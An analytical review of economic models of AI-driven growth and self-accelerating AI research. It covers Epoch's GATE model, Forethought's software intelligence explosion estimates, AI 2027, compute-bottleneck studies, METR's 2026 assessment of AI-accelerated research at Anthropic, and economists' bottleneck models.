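f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log X − log X₀) / (log X₁ − log X₀)

X is the size of the largest training run in effective compute, adjusted upward because letting AI think for longer can partly replace training. AI can do only the initial share f₀, about 10% of tasks, when X is below X₀, and all tasks once X reaches X₁. Epoch AI's documentation sets X₁ at 10^36.5 operations and X₀ about six orders of magnitude lower, so each tenfold increase in X between those points adds about 15 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do.

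The rest of the compute runs "digital workers". Matching one person takes 10^15 effective operations a year on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. A dollar's worth of 2025 chips could do the work of a thousand people on the easiest task, but replacing one person on the hardest would take a million dollars' worth. Hardware and software together initially improve about 2.2-fold a year, which would cut the cost of replacing that person to $10,000 in roughly six years.

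In the third part, people and digital workers combine with ordinary capital to produce output:

N = (average of nᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ) and Y = A·N^0.65·K^0.35

Here nᵢ is the amount of work people and AI together do on task i, N is total effective labour, K is ordinary capital, and A is general technology, which stays constant. The default ρ is −0.65, compared with −0.5 in Davidson's model, so a shortage of work on one task limits total effective labour slightly more. If people moved to the remaining tasks, unlimited AI on 30% of tasks would multiply effective labour by about 2.5, and unlimited AI on half of them would multiply it by about 5.8. Some of the extra output then pays for more chips and research, and the loop starts again.

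### Investors who look ahead

GATE does not simulate companies or markets. An imaginary "social planner" divides up the world's output each year so as to maximise

∫ e^(−(β−n)t) · (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) dt

where c is consumption per person and n is population growth. The discount rate β is 5% a year. At the default η of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth 63% less to someone who consumes twice as much. The planner weighs a dollar of consumption today against what it could produce later, and invests until the last dollar in each use is equally valuable. By the Ramsey rule, if consumption per person is growing by 20% a year, an investment has to return 34% a year to be worthwhile.

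Investment in AI can clear even that bar because full automation would be worth so much. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) put the world's total pay at around $50 trillion a year, much of which AI would capture if it could do every job. Bringing full automation forward by six months might then be worth about $25 trillion. The planner knows from the start that full automation is possible, so it invests long before the benefits arrive. In Davidson's 2023 model, by contrast, investment follows a fixed rule and rises only once AI can already do some of the work.

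What restrains the planner is the difficulty of expanding chip production quickly. If the world adds new computing power equal to a fraction x of what it already has, the default settings multiply the usual price by

[(1 + 2x)^4 − 1] / 8x

Expanding the stock of chips by 50% in one year costs 3.75 times the usual price per unit. Doubling it costs ten times the usual price, and tripling it costs 39 times. The exponent of 4 rests on little more than a judgement that chips are harder to scale up than ordinary capital. Epoch considers values from 3 to 5, which put the price per unit for doubling the stock at about four times the usual price at the low end and 24 times at the high end.

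### The default results

With the model's default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Growth can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI can do between 50% and 70% of them. Potlogea and Ho considered the 2027 figure extremely unlikely but were surprised that growth rose so much before full automation. Epoch AI (2025) reported in *GATE*, its announcement of the model, that even under cautious assumptions the world would have enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

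The model produces no figures for wages, prices or interest rates, because it contains no markets. Its production function suggests that competitive wages would rise while some tasks still needed people, because their work would become more valuable as AI made everything else abundant. It also suggests that after full automation, no employer would pay a person more than the cost of running a digital worker.

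The high growth rates depend on the speed of automation as well as its extent. If AI took forty years to reach 30% of tasks, the 2.5-fold gain in effective labour would add only a little over 2% a year to growth. In GATE, AI reaches that share within a few years because the planner spends so much, so the model's growth results are only as believable as its investment results.

Epoch built three optional additions that make the model's projections more conservative. The first prevents people who lose a task to AI from moving to other tasks. The second makes investors unsure how much AI will ever be able to do, and the third reduces the return they expect from research, since companies capture only part of its benefits. With all three switched on, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and still becomes explosive around full automation.

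This test is weaker than it appears. Potlogea and Ho set the research penalty to 10, so the planner counts each dollar of research as ten cents when making its plans. But because λ is 0.14, a tenfold cut in research spending reduces the expected rate of progress by only 28%. By contrast, a company that captured a tenth of the benefits of its research would see its return fall by 90%. The penalty also doesn't apply to spending on chips, though rival companies might compete away much of the profit from those too.

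The test of uncertainty has a similar weakness. Investors initially assign a 50% chance to AI never doing more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance to it doing all of them. They invest more cautiously until AI passes 30%, and then become certain of full automation. In every run, the most optimistic of the possibilities they consider turns out to be correct, so the results show the effect of investors' caution only when full automation succeeds.

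Users can also set a permanent limit on automation. According to the documentation, the path up to the limit usually looks similar if the limit is high enough, but what happens afterwards is very different. If people always had to do 20% of tasks, unlimited AI would multiply effective labour about 59-fold, and output would eventually rise by the same factor as ordinary capital caught up. If displaced workers could not change tasks, the gain would be only 12-fold, slightly less than the nearly fourteenfold rise in Davidson's definition of explosive growth.

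### Investment as a test of the model

GATE's default planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Actual spending by the major AI companies was around $200 billion in 2024, according to the documentation. The $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate project over several years equals about a week of the planner's spending. Adding the research penalty hardly changes the first-year figure, and adding investor uncertainty as well lowers it only to about 15% of world output.

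Part of the gap arises because the simulation starts at the best possible level of investment, regardless of what the world was spending before. Potlogea and Ho suggest other explanations, including fear of regulation or special taxes, doubt about the cost of robots, and people's tendency to assume that things will stay normal. They also accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. Even so, they treat the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI.

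That inference is weak, because when a model's first prediction is wrong by a factor of more than a hundred, the most likely explanation is that the model leaves out something important. GATE's planner knows that AI will be able to do every job and roughly how much computing power that will take. Real investors know neither, and even if they guess correctly, they cannot collect all the world's wages.

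Spending has been rising in 2026 but remains very far below GATE's path. Even after doubling, large technology companies' bond sales up to mid-August came to less than 1% of what the default planner would have spent in a year. Bond sales understate the companies' investment, because they also pay for data centres out of profits. In a 2026 working paper, Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter cite a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the industry's infrastructure spending will reach several trillion dollars a year by 2028 or 2029. Even $3 trillion would be less than 3% of world output.

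Wachter and Wachter reverse GATE's reasoning. They take actual investment as given and use a model of rare productivity booms to infer how much growth investors expect from AI. This seems a better use of the data, because it doesn't require investors to know the future. But it shows only what investors believe, and they may be wrong.

### Limits and outside reviews

GATE's largest omission is general technological progress. AI in the model improves chips and algorithms, but not other technologies such as engines or drugs. The paper explains that including such progress would often make output tend to infinity, which would make the planner's problem very hard to solve. Explosive growth in GATE therefore comes from a rapidly growing stock of workers and machines. The feedback through ideas that is central to the 2021 report operates only within computing. The documentation warns that the model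 is likely to be unreliable close to full automation and afterwards, when the planner stops training AI because no tasks are left to automate.

Other omissions make growth look too fast. GATE has no regulation, no shortage of training data and no robots, and without robots in the model, software can replace a bricklayer as easily as an accountant. The paper mentions research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs larger than 10^28 to 10^31 operations. Even after software has reached its ceiling and AI thinks for as long as is useful, full automation in the default settings needs a run of about 10^30 actual operations, which is within that range.

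Some of the inputs already look dated. In GATE, software efficiency initially grows by 70% a year, but Ho and colleagues later estimated a sixfold annual gain. At that rate, software efficiency would reach GATE's ceiling in about five years.

Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the paper for Epoch, admired its treatment of technology and recommended publishing it. His main concern was that the model keeps ρ fixed. He thought AI that now helps experts by doing their routine work might later supervise or replace them, and that many of the model's predictions could depend on this. Because companies ignore the dangers of AI research as well as its wider benefits, he also doubted that they invest less in it than would be best for society. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought GATE represented the step from AI revenue to new chip factories better than earlier takeoff models, including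 Davidson's.

Potlogea and Ho found it reassuring that sceptical economists considered the model too aggressive while some AI researchers considered it too conservative, but errors in opposite directions need not cancel out. They draw a more modest conclusion than the simulations suggest, which is that nobody should be almost certain either that explosive growth will happen this century or that it won't.

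Epoch AI planned a follow-up paper and a study of which inputs matter most. In its 2026 article *How close is AI to taking my job?*, it asked AI systems to rebuild the website for the original version of GATE from the published description. The article describes the model as having more than forty parameters and add-ons that can make it especially unstable.

### What GATE took from Davidson

GATE draws most clearly on Davidson's 2023 takeoff report. The paper credits him with inspiring its link between compute and automation, and it adopts his idea of a compute gap between early and full automation and his method for estimating the greatest possible efficiency of chips. Its default value for the returns to hardware research, 5.2, is his estimate, and its value for software, 1.25, is the figure he used. The training requirement comes from Cotra, whose work Davidson also relied on.

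The rest of GATE draws on ideas common in growth economics. Its research equation comes from Jones's 1995 paper, and its planner follows a tradition of growth models that Frank Ramsey began in the 1920s. On the wider debate about AI and growth, the paper cites Aghion and his co-authors, Nordhaus, Trammell and Korinek, and the 2023 review by Erdil and Besiroglu. It does not cite Davidson's 2021 report. Any influence that report had on GATE came indirectly, through his later model and the 2023 review.

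Davidson measured takeoff in years and counted only cognitive tasks, while GATE includes physical tasks and shows how fast the economy grows at each level of automation. In Davidson's model, AI also does some of the research on chips and algorithms, whereas research in GATE depends only on how much money the planner spends on it, so AI speeds it up mainly by making the world richer.

### Broad automation or research first

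Two of GATE's contributors, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argued in Epoch AI's 2025 *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI will matter most in ordinary work. Karnofsky had built his argument on PASTA, AI that automates science and technology. Erdil and Barnett accept that such AI could add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they think the same systems would be worth more doing all other work.

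Their main evidence is American growth from 1988 to 2022, when output per hour of work rose by about 1.9% a year. They attribute roughly 0.2 percentage points of that to private research and another 0.2 to public research, together about a fifth of the total. About half of the growth came from giving workers more and better equipment, and the rest came from factors like better management and learning on the job. American employers also spend about twenty times as much on labour overall as on research labour. They argue that anyone who wants to create the most value should automate whatever costs the most.

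The figure of one fifth probably understates research's importance, since companies buy new equipment partly because new technology makes it worth buying. In standard growth theory, with labour's share at 60%, each 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output per worker by about 1.7%, because it also leads to more investment. On that basis, research accounts for about a third of the growth. Erdil and Barnett also note that output is only half as responsive to research spending as to labour, even in the estimates of Bloom and his co-authors, which attribute all technological progress to research.

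Their second argument is that research is hard to automate. They took 14 tasks from an American survey of what medical scientists do, and judged that only six needed only abstract reasoning. The others involved handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or managing long studies. They argue that by the time AI could do all this, it could already do most ordinary jobs. People would live through several waves of job losses before science sped up dramatically, and public opinion about AI would change long before then.

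Those who expect research to be automated first reply that medical science is the wrong example. AI research takes place mostly on computers, and AI companies know the work well and have detailed records of it. Its staff are so highly paid that replacing them would make sense even while AI was expensive to run. Mistakes matter less than in surgery because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, and few regulations require a human researcher. METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress fits this view, although the size of AI's contribution is disputed.

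The two sides are partly answering different questions. AI companies could automate much of their own research first and still earn most of their money from ordinary office work. Economic value is also a poor guide to what matters most for national power or human welfare. A lead in weapons research could be decisive while adding little to GDP, and a cure for cancer would be worth far more to patients than its price.

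The most important disagreement for growth is whether automated AI research could accelerate independently of the rest of the economy. Erdil and Barnett think it would soon run short of computing power for experiments, and more chips would require factories, power stations and the people or machines to build them. They calculate that the acceleration would end before software became ten times as efficient if researchers and computing power were as hard to substitute for each other as labour and capital are in American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution is about 0.7. They acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research.

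## Models of AI research that speeds itself up, 2025 to 2026

Erdil and Barnett expected automated AI research to run short of computing power before it had accelerated very far. In 2025 and 2026 several groups examined this question by modelling AI research separately from the rest of the economy. In these models, progress can speed up without robots, new factories or customers, as long as AI takes over the work of the people who improve it.

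This loop is one part of the feedback in the 2021 report, in which AI could produce new ideas about anything, from drugs to power stations. The newer models cover only ideas about AI algorithms and training methods, and sometimes chips. Researchers call it a "software intelligence explosion" when AI progress accelerates because AI keeps improving AI software, with no increase in hardware.

### How the loop depends on r

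Whether such an explosion happens depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. The newer models represent this with r, the returns to research parameter in Davidson's 2023 model. This parameter is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles.

Suppose that AI does all the research and the hardware never changes. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives the time each doubling takes relative to the one before:

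2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes six months, the results are as follows:

| r | Time relative to the previous doubling | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for unlimited doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 29 months | no limit |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6 months | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.1 months | 55 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.75 months | 29 months |

At r = 1.2, software efficiency would become infinite in about 55 months, so growth must reach some physical limit before then. The first twenty doublings, which make software a million times as efficient, take about 50 months. A limit beyond that point would therefore have little effect on the date of the explosion but a large effect on its size. At r = 0.8, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

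The formula assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful work in a year. If they partly duplicate each other's work, the ratio becomes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)), where λ is as in Jones's equation and r is the long-run return after duplication. At λ = 0.5 and r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last, and the 55 months become about nine years. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1, but the acceleration can be slow if r is only slightly above 1.

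Measuring r requires the growth rates of software efficiency and cumulative research input. At the sixfold annual gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, efficiency doubles about 2.6 times a year. That makes r 1.3 if cumulative input doubles twice a year, or 0.86 if it doubles three times. The growth rate of input depends heavily on what is counted, because AI companies have added researchers and computers at very different rates, so r can be above or below 1, depending on the weight given to each.

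Any such estimate also comes from years when inputs grew fairly steadily, but the models apply it to years when input growth would be unsteady. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which models shortages of labour, computing power and data in AI research, lists the return to research when growth is not steady among what still needs to be measured.

### Forethought's estimates

Forethought, a research organisation that Davidson had joined, made the most detailed attempts to quantify the loop. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) found that AI software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing, which puts r above 1. They argued that if this held after full automation, the first AI systems able to do all AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months on the same computers.

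Their evidence came largely from estimates that Besiroglu and his colleagues had made in 2024 for several kinds of software. The estimates of r varied considerably, from about 1.4 for computer vision to about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Nobody can say with much confidence which is the better guide to today's language models, let alone to future systems.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned the argument into a simulation. They drew r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. They assumed that software would improve 2 to 32 times faster as soon as AI took over the research, with the range centred on 8. The simulation also took into account the distance to the limits of software and the degree to which extra AI researchers duplicate each other's work.

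The initial jump in the speed of progress matters about as much as r. At a sixfold rise per year, software efficiency doubles every 4.6 months. If full automation made it improve eight times as fast, the first doubling would take about two and a half weeks. At r = 1.2, with no duplication, efficiency would then approach infinity within about five months.

At r = 0.8, the same jump still produces about nine doublings in the first year, equal to three and a half years of software progress at the old pace. Each doubling takes longer than the last because the loop is too weak to sustain itself, but the first year might still look much like an explosion to people living through it.

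This helps to explain why Forethought's paper gives a probability of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but only about 20% that it would compress more than ten. A "year of progress" here means a year at the recent overall rate, which includes gains from growing computing power, so software improvements alone would have to match that rate while hardware stayed constant. Any growth in computing power during the explosion would add further progress.

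The figure of 20% depends on guesses about how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden based those guesses on interviews about how much more efficient than the human brain an AI might become. In comments on the paper's LessWrong version, Davidson agreed that the limits were far more uncertain than the simulations allowed, and that a wider range would give more weight to really dramatic explosions. It would presumably also give more weight to early stops, though no simulated outcome can be shorter than the nearest limit that anyone thinks worth including.

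The link to the 2021 report is indirect. In their account of earlier work, Davidson and Houlden name Eth and Davidson, the 2023 takeoff model and the 2024 estimates of research returns. Their equations come from the semi-endogenous growth theory that the 2021 report used, and their requirement that r exceed 1 is a special case of the report's condition for accelerating growth. If output plays no part (α = 0) and machines do all the research, that condition reduces to λ/(1−φ) > 1, which is r > 1. The 2021 report sketched this case in its discussion of diminishing returns, and four years later it had become the main model.

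### Human work that remains

The simple loop begins only when AI does all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers the period before that and separates two kinds of improvement that r combines. Efficiency gains let the same computers do more of the work AI can already do, while capability gains shrink the share of tasks that only people can do.

In its model, a 1% improvement in technology raises AI's research input per unit of computing by η% and cuts f, the share of research tasks that only humans can do, by μ%. Research tasks are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity σ below 1. Once AI work is plentiful, the human-only tasks therefore limit research output, which is proportional to (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)). Erdil and Besiroglu used the same expression for the whole economy. A 1% improvement in technology then raises research output by μ/(1−σ)%,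 and η has no effect.

With σ at 0.5 and r at 1.2, the loop accelerates if μ is above about 0.42. If μ is zero, the loop stalls however efficient the software becomes, because even a thousand times as many AI assistants would still have to wait for the same few people to decide what to try next. Most measurements of algorithmic progress concern some form of efficiency, so they don't capture the quantity that matters more in this model, at least until no tasks are left for humans. The model leaves out shortages of computing power, so it describes only how well AI can replace human thought.

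### Feedback through chips and other research

*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI can increase its own numbers. AI can improve AI software, design better chips, and help build more chip factories. The software loop is the fastest because a company can copy a new algorithm to all its machines in an afternoon. The chip design loop is slower because manufacturers have to make the new chips, and the factory loop is slower still because it needs construction, machinery and power.

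Slower loops can still make acceleration more likely. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a companion note by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), who call it rough, uses mathematics by Basil Halperin and Tom Houlden to work out when each loop would speed up. Halperin had earlier co-written the argument from interest rates. The fuller treatment, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, appeared in April 2026 as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. It treats research as a network of sectors in which discoveries in one make research in others more productive, and derives the condition under which growth in the whole network explodes.

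A two-sector example shows why the network matters. Let AI do all software research and some hardware research, and let a be the exponent on AI's work in the hardware part. The total amount of AI work depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. If AI work grows by 1%, software eventually improves by r_S per cent and hardware by a·r_H per cent, so the two together accelerate if

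r_S + a·r_H > 1

With a pessimistic value of 0.8 for software, the speed-up would die out if it relied on software alone. With Davidson's 2023 estimate of 5 for hardware, *a* needs to be only 0.04 to sustain it, so a small contribution from AI to chip research would be enough.

An exponent that stays fixed as AI work multiplies implies an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between AI and everything else in chip research, a knife-edge assumption that Davidson distrusted in 2021. The condition also doesn't determine how fast output grows. New chips take years to get from a design to a data centre, so a combined loop could satisfy the inequality by a wide margin and still double its output no faster than the semiconductor industry can replace its products.

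This paper is the closest of the newer work to the 2021 report. It returns to explosive growth as the outcome of interest, and two of its four authors took part in the original exchange, Davidson as author and Korinek as reviewer. It also addresses a weakness in the 2021 sketch of a loop that runs through AI technology. That sketch assumed that progress in computing would carry over to other fields, whereas the new paper uses a network model in which the size of the carry-over has to be estimated. However, reliable estimates of spillovers between research fields are scarce, and there is little historical evidence on spillovers from AI to medicine or construction.

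### AI 2027 and its successor

The best-known forecast of self-accelerating AI research came from outside growth economics. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It tells the story of an American AI company that automates its own research during 2027, and a supplement on takeoff explains the story's pace.

The supplement divides the progress to superintelligence into milestones. The first is a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the programming side of AI research better and faster than the best human engineers. Next come AI that matches the best researchers at everything, AI that far exceeds them, and finally superintelligence. The forecasters estimated how long people would take to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help, then divided that time by the speed-up AI would provide at that stage. They put the speed-up at about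 5 times for the superhuman coder and 25 times for the AI that matches the best researchers. At a speed-up of 5, four years of work would take less than ten months, and the speed-up keeps increasing during that time. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence around the end of that year.

This method accounts for diminishing returns in its estimates of how long the research would take humans alone, and does not use r or any equation from the 2021 report. The forecast is easy to follow, but it is hard to check because those estimates are judgements about research that nobody has done. If the later gaps would take people centuries instead of decades, even very large speed-ups would not close them in a year.

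In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the method with a model that most closely resembles Davidson's 2023 takeoff model. AI coding work and computing power combine to produce experiments, "research taste" determines how much researchers learn from each one, and ideas get harder to find as software improves. Better taste alone can then cause an explosion, if AI improves its own choice of experiments faster than ideas get harder to find. The new model's forecast for full automation of coding was about three years later than the old one's, mainly because its estimates of the speed-ups before that point were smaller. It shares its theory of diminishing returns with the 2021 report.

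The dates in the new model come from extrapolating METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The longest tasks in METR's collection took about 16 hours, so the forecast is about results on a test with longer tasks, which nobody had built. The time horizon might rise ever faster because AI progress is accelerating, but it might also do so under steady progress, if a system that can do a month's work needs little extra ability to do a year's.

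By 2026, economic modelers and scenario writers were drawing on each other's work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast along with Kremer's study of ancient populations, the chapter by Aghion and his co-authors, and half a dozen of Davidson's later papers.

### Computing power for experiments

All these models need an assumption about what happens when millions of AI researchers suddenly become available but the computing power for their experiments does not grow. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. If the two carry equal weight and the elasticity is 0.5, unlimited researchers on fixed hardware would at most double the pace of research. At 0.7, the manufacturing figure that Erdil and Barnett borrowed, the limit would be about fivefold, and above 1 there would be no limit.

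*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing from the AI industry itself. Whitfill and Wu assembled figures on staff, pay and research computing for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used each company's purchases to infer how easily it can swap one input for the other. If pay doubles relative to the price of computing, a company with an elasticity of 2 will use four times as much computing per researcher, while one with an elasticity near zero will hardly change the mix.

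In their baseline model, the elasticity was well above 1. Companies had responded to cheaper computing by using far more of it per researcher. This suggested that AI researchers could also substitute for computing, so an explosion would not have to wait for more hardware.

Their alternative model measures computing power by how many experiments it can run at close to the size of the best current models, since those may be the experiments that matter most. Such experiments need more computing power as the best models grow. If a company's research computing grows tenfold but so does the computing needed to train its largest model, the company can run no more full-scale experiments than before. Measured this way, computing per researcher had barely responded to falling prices, and the estimated elasticity was about zero, which would mean that extra researchers add almost nothing.

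The same data thus support one model in which an explosion can happen and another in which it cannot. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their measures of pay and research computing are limited, and they hope to run randomised trials. More years of the same figures might not help much. Computing became cheaper, pay rose and companies grew for many other reasons throughout the period, so a decade of data from four companies offers few independent chances to see how one input replaces another. The choice between the models depends on whether small experiments reliably predict what will work at full scale, which researchers inside the companies could probably judge better than someone running a regression.

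*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill's later work with Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, rules out a software-only explosion by assumption, because its research equation has experimental computing in place of researchers. It is therefore a useful forecast of what happens if AI researchers make little difference, but it isn't evidence that they will make little difference.

Eth and Davidson had considered the objection before these estimates appeared. They granted that a fixed stock of computers limits how many experiments can run at once, and that each new generation of AI might take months to train. But they pointed out that algorithmic improvements have historically also reduced the computation needed for experiments and training runs. If an algorithm needs a tenth of the computation, the same machines can run ten times as many experiments.

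That is a good reply to the claim that the number of experiments is fixed. It works less well if only full-scale experiments count, because researchers would want to use the efficiency gain to improve the best model, and a full-scale experiment would again take up all the available compute. The same tradeoff applies to training time. A tenfold gain in efficiency could shorten a three-month training run to nine days, but only if the developer accepts a model no more capable than the last one.

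In Whitfill and Wu's alternative model, full-scale experiments have to grow along with the largest training run. During a software explosion hardware is fixed, so the largest run would stop growing. Research would then continue at a constant rate, with efficiency gains gradually slowing. This would not be an explosion, but it is a milder result than an elasticity of zero first suggests.

Even a modest allowance for computing raises the r needed for the loop to accelerate. Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula Tadepalli adopts, takes software progress to be proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Past estimates of r cover years in which both inputs were growing. If only labour can grow, each doubling of it counts for 0.55 of a doubling of research, so the historical r has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for that to happen. An r of 1.2 supports an explosion if it already allows for fixed hardware,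 but not if it was measured on total inputs, so readers comparing estimates from different papers need to check which kind each one is.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Nearly all of this was theory until November 2026, when METR's assessment of Anthropic provided the first detailed outside measurement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, conducted about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI.

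The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the scores of the public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by a return to the old pace.

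When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do. The choice of baseline also matters, because METR's comparison period starts almost exactly when progress across the industry sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score in the industry began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. If Anthropic had followed the industry's trend, its present pace would be more than three times that of 2022 and 2023. If it adopted the new methods late, as nostalgebraist suggests, part of its recent doubling is the same speedup that its competitors had a year or so earlier.

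METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human direction, although some staff saw early signs that this was coming. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, a finding Lorica (2026) stresses in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic redacted METR's discussion of particular bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot see the reasoning behind this conclusion.

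A doubling of the overall pace of progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that increase in three steps. First, progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute, and only the algorithms have sped up, so they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Second, better algorithms come from both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, research labour must be four to nine times as productive, the square of the algorithmic speedup. Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She arrives at a roughly tenfold increase in productivity, close to the twelvefold increase that Anthropic's staff report.

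Her second step assumes that AI did not increase the supply of computing for experiments, and Tadepalli disputes this assumption. With Greenblatt's exponents, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast requires research labour to be 5.3 times as productive if computing stays on its previous trend, but only 2.5 times as productive if computing rises in proportion to labour. Tadepalli concludes that limits on research computing would be effective regulation. The same reasoning applies to the software intelligence explosion, since an acceleration that needs more computers at every step would slow down on fixed hardware.

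Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast during the year, according to Mowshowitz. Earlier in 2026, he had argued in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fourfold gain in research labour would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, and said he would shorten his forecasts a great deal if he came to believe in such a gain. He was a well-informed sceptic of large speed-ups, so the size of his error is some evidence that the effect is real, but this was one forecast of a quantity that nobody had measured well.

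Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. On 2 November, shortly before METR's assessment, the company wrote in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it might imminently meet this threshold. On 10 November, shortly after the assessment, it said that it had. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company must "observe or expect" two years' worth of progress, at the earlier pace, in a single year. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the gain, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

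Anthropic said it based the decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. A few days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had called it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the line by 15 July. In its public report in August, Anthropic had put the acceleration below a factor of two. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the private version implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July. METR's confidence interval is so wide that the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters very little except for the wording of a policy.

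None of these figures is an estimate of r. Software's growth rate is r times the growth rate of cumulative research input, both before and after AI began to help, so r cancels when one pace is divided by the other. A doubling of the pace therefore means that research input is accumulating about twice as fast (somewhat more, once training compute is set aside), whether r is 0.8 or 1.2. Finding r would require the absolute figures for algorithmic progress, research labour and experimental computing. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress and other intermediate measures, but Anthropic redacted them.

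Before November 2026 it was reasonable to doubt that AI short of full automation could speed up research at a leading company by more than a few per cent. METR's findings make that doubt hard to sustain. They also fit the gradual acceleration in Davidson's 2023 model better than an acceleration that starts suddenly once AI has replaced the last researcher. Mowshowitz puts the speed-up several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

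Cotra goes further, arguing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on r and on the supply of computers. In the 2023 model, a single large gain in research productivity sharply raises software growth, but the effect fades over several years as the easy ideas run out. For the first year, this looks identical to an acceleration that feeds on itself. The condition r > 1 predicts acceleration when AI works alone on a fixed amount of hardware, but Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout METR's period and people were still directing the work. The closest available test would be for a company to hold its research computing steady for about a year while its models improved, but no leading developer has an incentive to do this.

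## Economists' models of bottlenecks

Academic economists' main objection to forecasts of explosive growth is that faster AI research would speed up the whole economy only as far as other work kept pace. Output depends on many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so the slow ones limit the total however quickly AI does the rest. Benjamin Jones and Vollrath raised versions of this objection when they reviewed the 2021 report. In 2026, two other economists published a detailed model of this constraint, fitted to American data. Their model still allows growth to explode, but usually much later than AI forecasters expect.

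### What happens when half the economy has no limit

Suppose that an economy consists of two equally weighted groups of tasks, such as writing and building, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. Total output is then

Y = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

where a and b are the amounts of writing and building. If both equal 1, output is 1. As writing becomes unlimited, its term disappears and output approaches 2, the same limit as in the bakery with one baker and any number of ovens. Making half the economy infinitely productive therefore only doubles total output, which is less than three years of growth at 30%. If all the writers became builders, b would double too and the limit would be 4.

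The limit disappears if machines can do both kinds of work. A hundredfold improvement in each group would raise output a hundredfold, and the economy could then expand by building more machines. Suppose machines worth $100 produce $40 of output a year, the economy invests 20% of its output, and 5% of machines wear out each year. The economy then grows 3% a year, rising to 11% if machines become twice as productive and 27% if they become four times as productive.

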